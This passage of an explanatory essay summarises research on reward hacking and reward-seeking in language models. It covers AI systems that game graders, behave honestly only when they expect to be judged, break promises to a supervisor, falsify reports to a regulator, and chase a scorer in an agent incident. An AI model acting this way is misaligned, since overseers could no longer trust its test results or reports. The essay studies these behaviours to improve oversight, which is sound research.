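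The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style requests. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it had tools and took actions. The overseer's judgement had corrected behaviour in the kind of situation it covered, and much less elsewhere. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better.

Another remedy was to say in the training instructions that hacking was acceptable in that environment. The model still learned to hack, but its misbehaviour in other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded actions were almost the same with and without this instruction, so reward alone did not determine what the model learned from them. This may be because permitted hacking doesn't teach the model to break rules.

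This experiment gives stronger causal evidence than OpenAI's retrospective review because the researchers compared training with and without successful hacks. But they deliberately taught the model about the hacks and chose environments where the hacks worked, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary training has the same result.

### Behaving well where it expects to be judged

An overseer's ratings can also teach an agent to do whatever its current judge rewards. While a careful overseer judges every attempt, such an agent may behave just like one that has learned to be honest. The two behave differently when an automatic check replaces the overseer or when they conclude that nobody is judging.

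Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define reward-seeking as basing behaviour on beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one example, they asked a model trained for general capability for a random odd number, but an apparently stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

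Written reasoning of this kind is suggestive, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. It may also distrust what researchers tell it in its instructions. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented articles, papers and textbook pages. One set described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a style of Python code, and a developer who preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences.

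They then measured how often each copy used list comprehensions. If the first copy used them 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 70 percentage points. If both copies always kept to the model's usual style, the gap would be zero, however often that style matched the grader's. Giving the grader and the developer opposite preferences also makes it less likely that a gap appears merely because the model has become more familiar with one style or treats it as everyone's preference.

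The researchers applied the test to several stages of a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small and changed less. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

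By late in the run, the model's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, though early on it had depended on this only a little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. An agent like this might pass an honesty test because it infers that the test rewards honesty. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

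A low rating for a hack might reduce this kind of agent's tendency to hack, or the agent might only learn that this particular overseer dislikes hacks. Either change improves its behaviour under the same overseer. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing models for reward-seeking during training, before they have learned to give the expected answers everywhere.

### Does reward become the goal?

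Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent on reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought and action came before it. The agent may end up with habits and preferences that don't involve reward, just as the agent in the coin example had learned to run right. An agent that skips difficult tests may do so without knowing that it is being scored.

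This position makes a difference to what training on an overseer's judgement can achieve. If reward leaves habits behind, consistently rewarding honest reports should produce an agent with a habit of making them, which might persist when nobody is checking. If the agent instead learns to pursue reward, its honesty should last only as long as honesty seems to pay. Changing an agent's beliefs about its grader can separate these possibilities:

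| What the agent has learned | If it comes to believe the grader rewards a hack | If it expects no grading |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow habit of hacking | Hacks in the same familiar way | Keeps the habit |
| An aversion to hacking | Remains honest | Remains honest |
| To do what earns reward | Hacks more often | Has no reason from reward to be honest |

The o3 results support the last row for the later stages of that run, because changing the model's belief about the grader changed its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The gap for list comprehensions was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 in the trained version. A second model, which seemed to have learned to hack less strongly, changed far less. Training on hacks can make a model more responsive to graders, even on harmless matters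 such as code style.

But the original gap of 33 points means reward-seeking is a matter of degree, and a single agent may combine it with fixed habits. Højmark and colleagues point out that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. Their test also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification or protect some other aim. These motives could lead to different behaviour in situations the test doesn't cover.

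The agents in the Hugging Face incident were preoccupied with the scorer, which looks like reward-seeking, and they acted on false beliefs about it. Yet some of them risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for other agents, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do. Some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have thought they had little to lose. A trained habit of helping other agents would also explain this behaviour.

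MacDiarmid and colleagues' result with changed instructions is the best evidence here for Turner's view, because nearly the same rewards led to very different dispositions. The o3 result, from a run that trained for capability without safety training, is the best evidence that some training still produces a policy that tracks its grader. Applying the same test to successive stages of an agent trained on an overseer's judgement would show whether approval produces a lasting habit of honesty or only a better model of the overseer.
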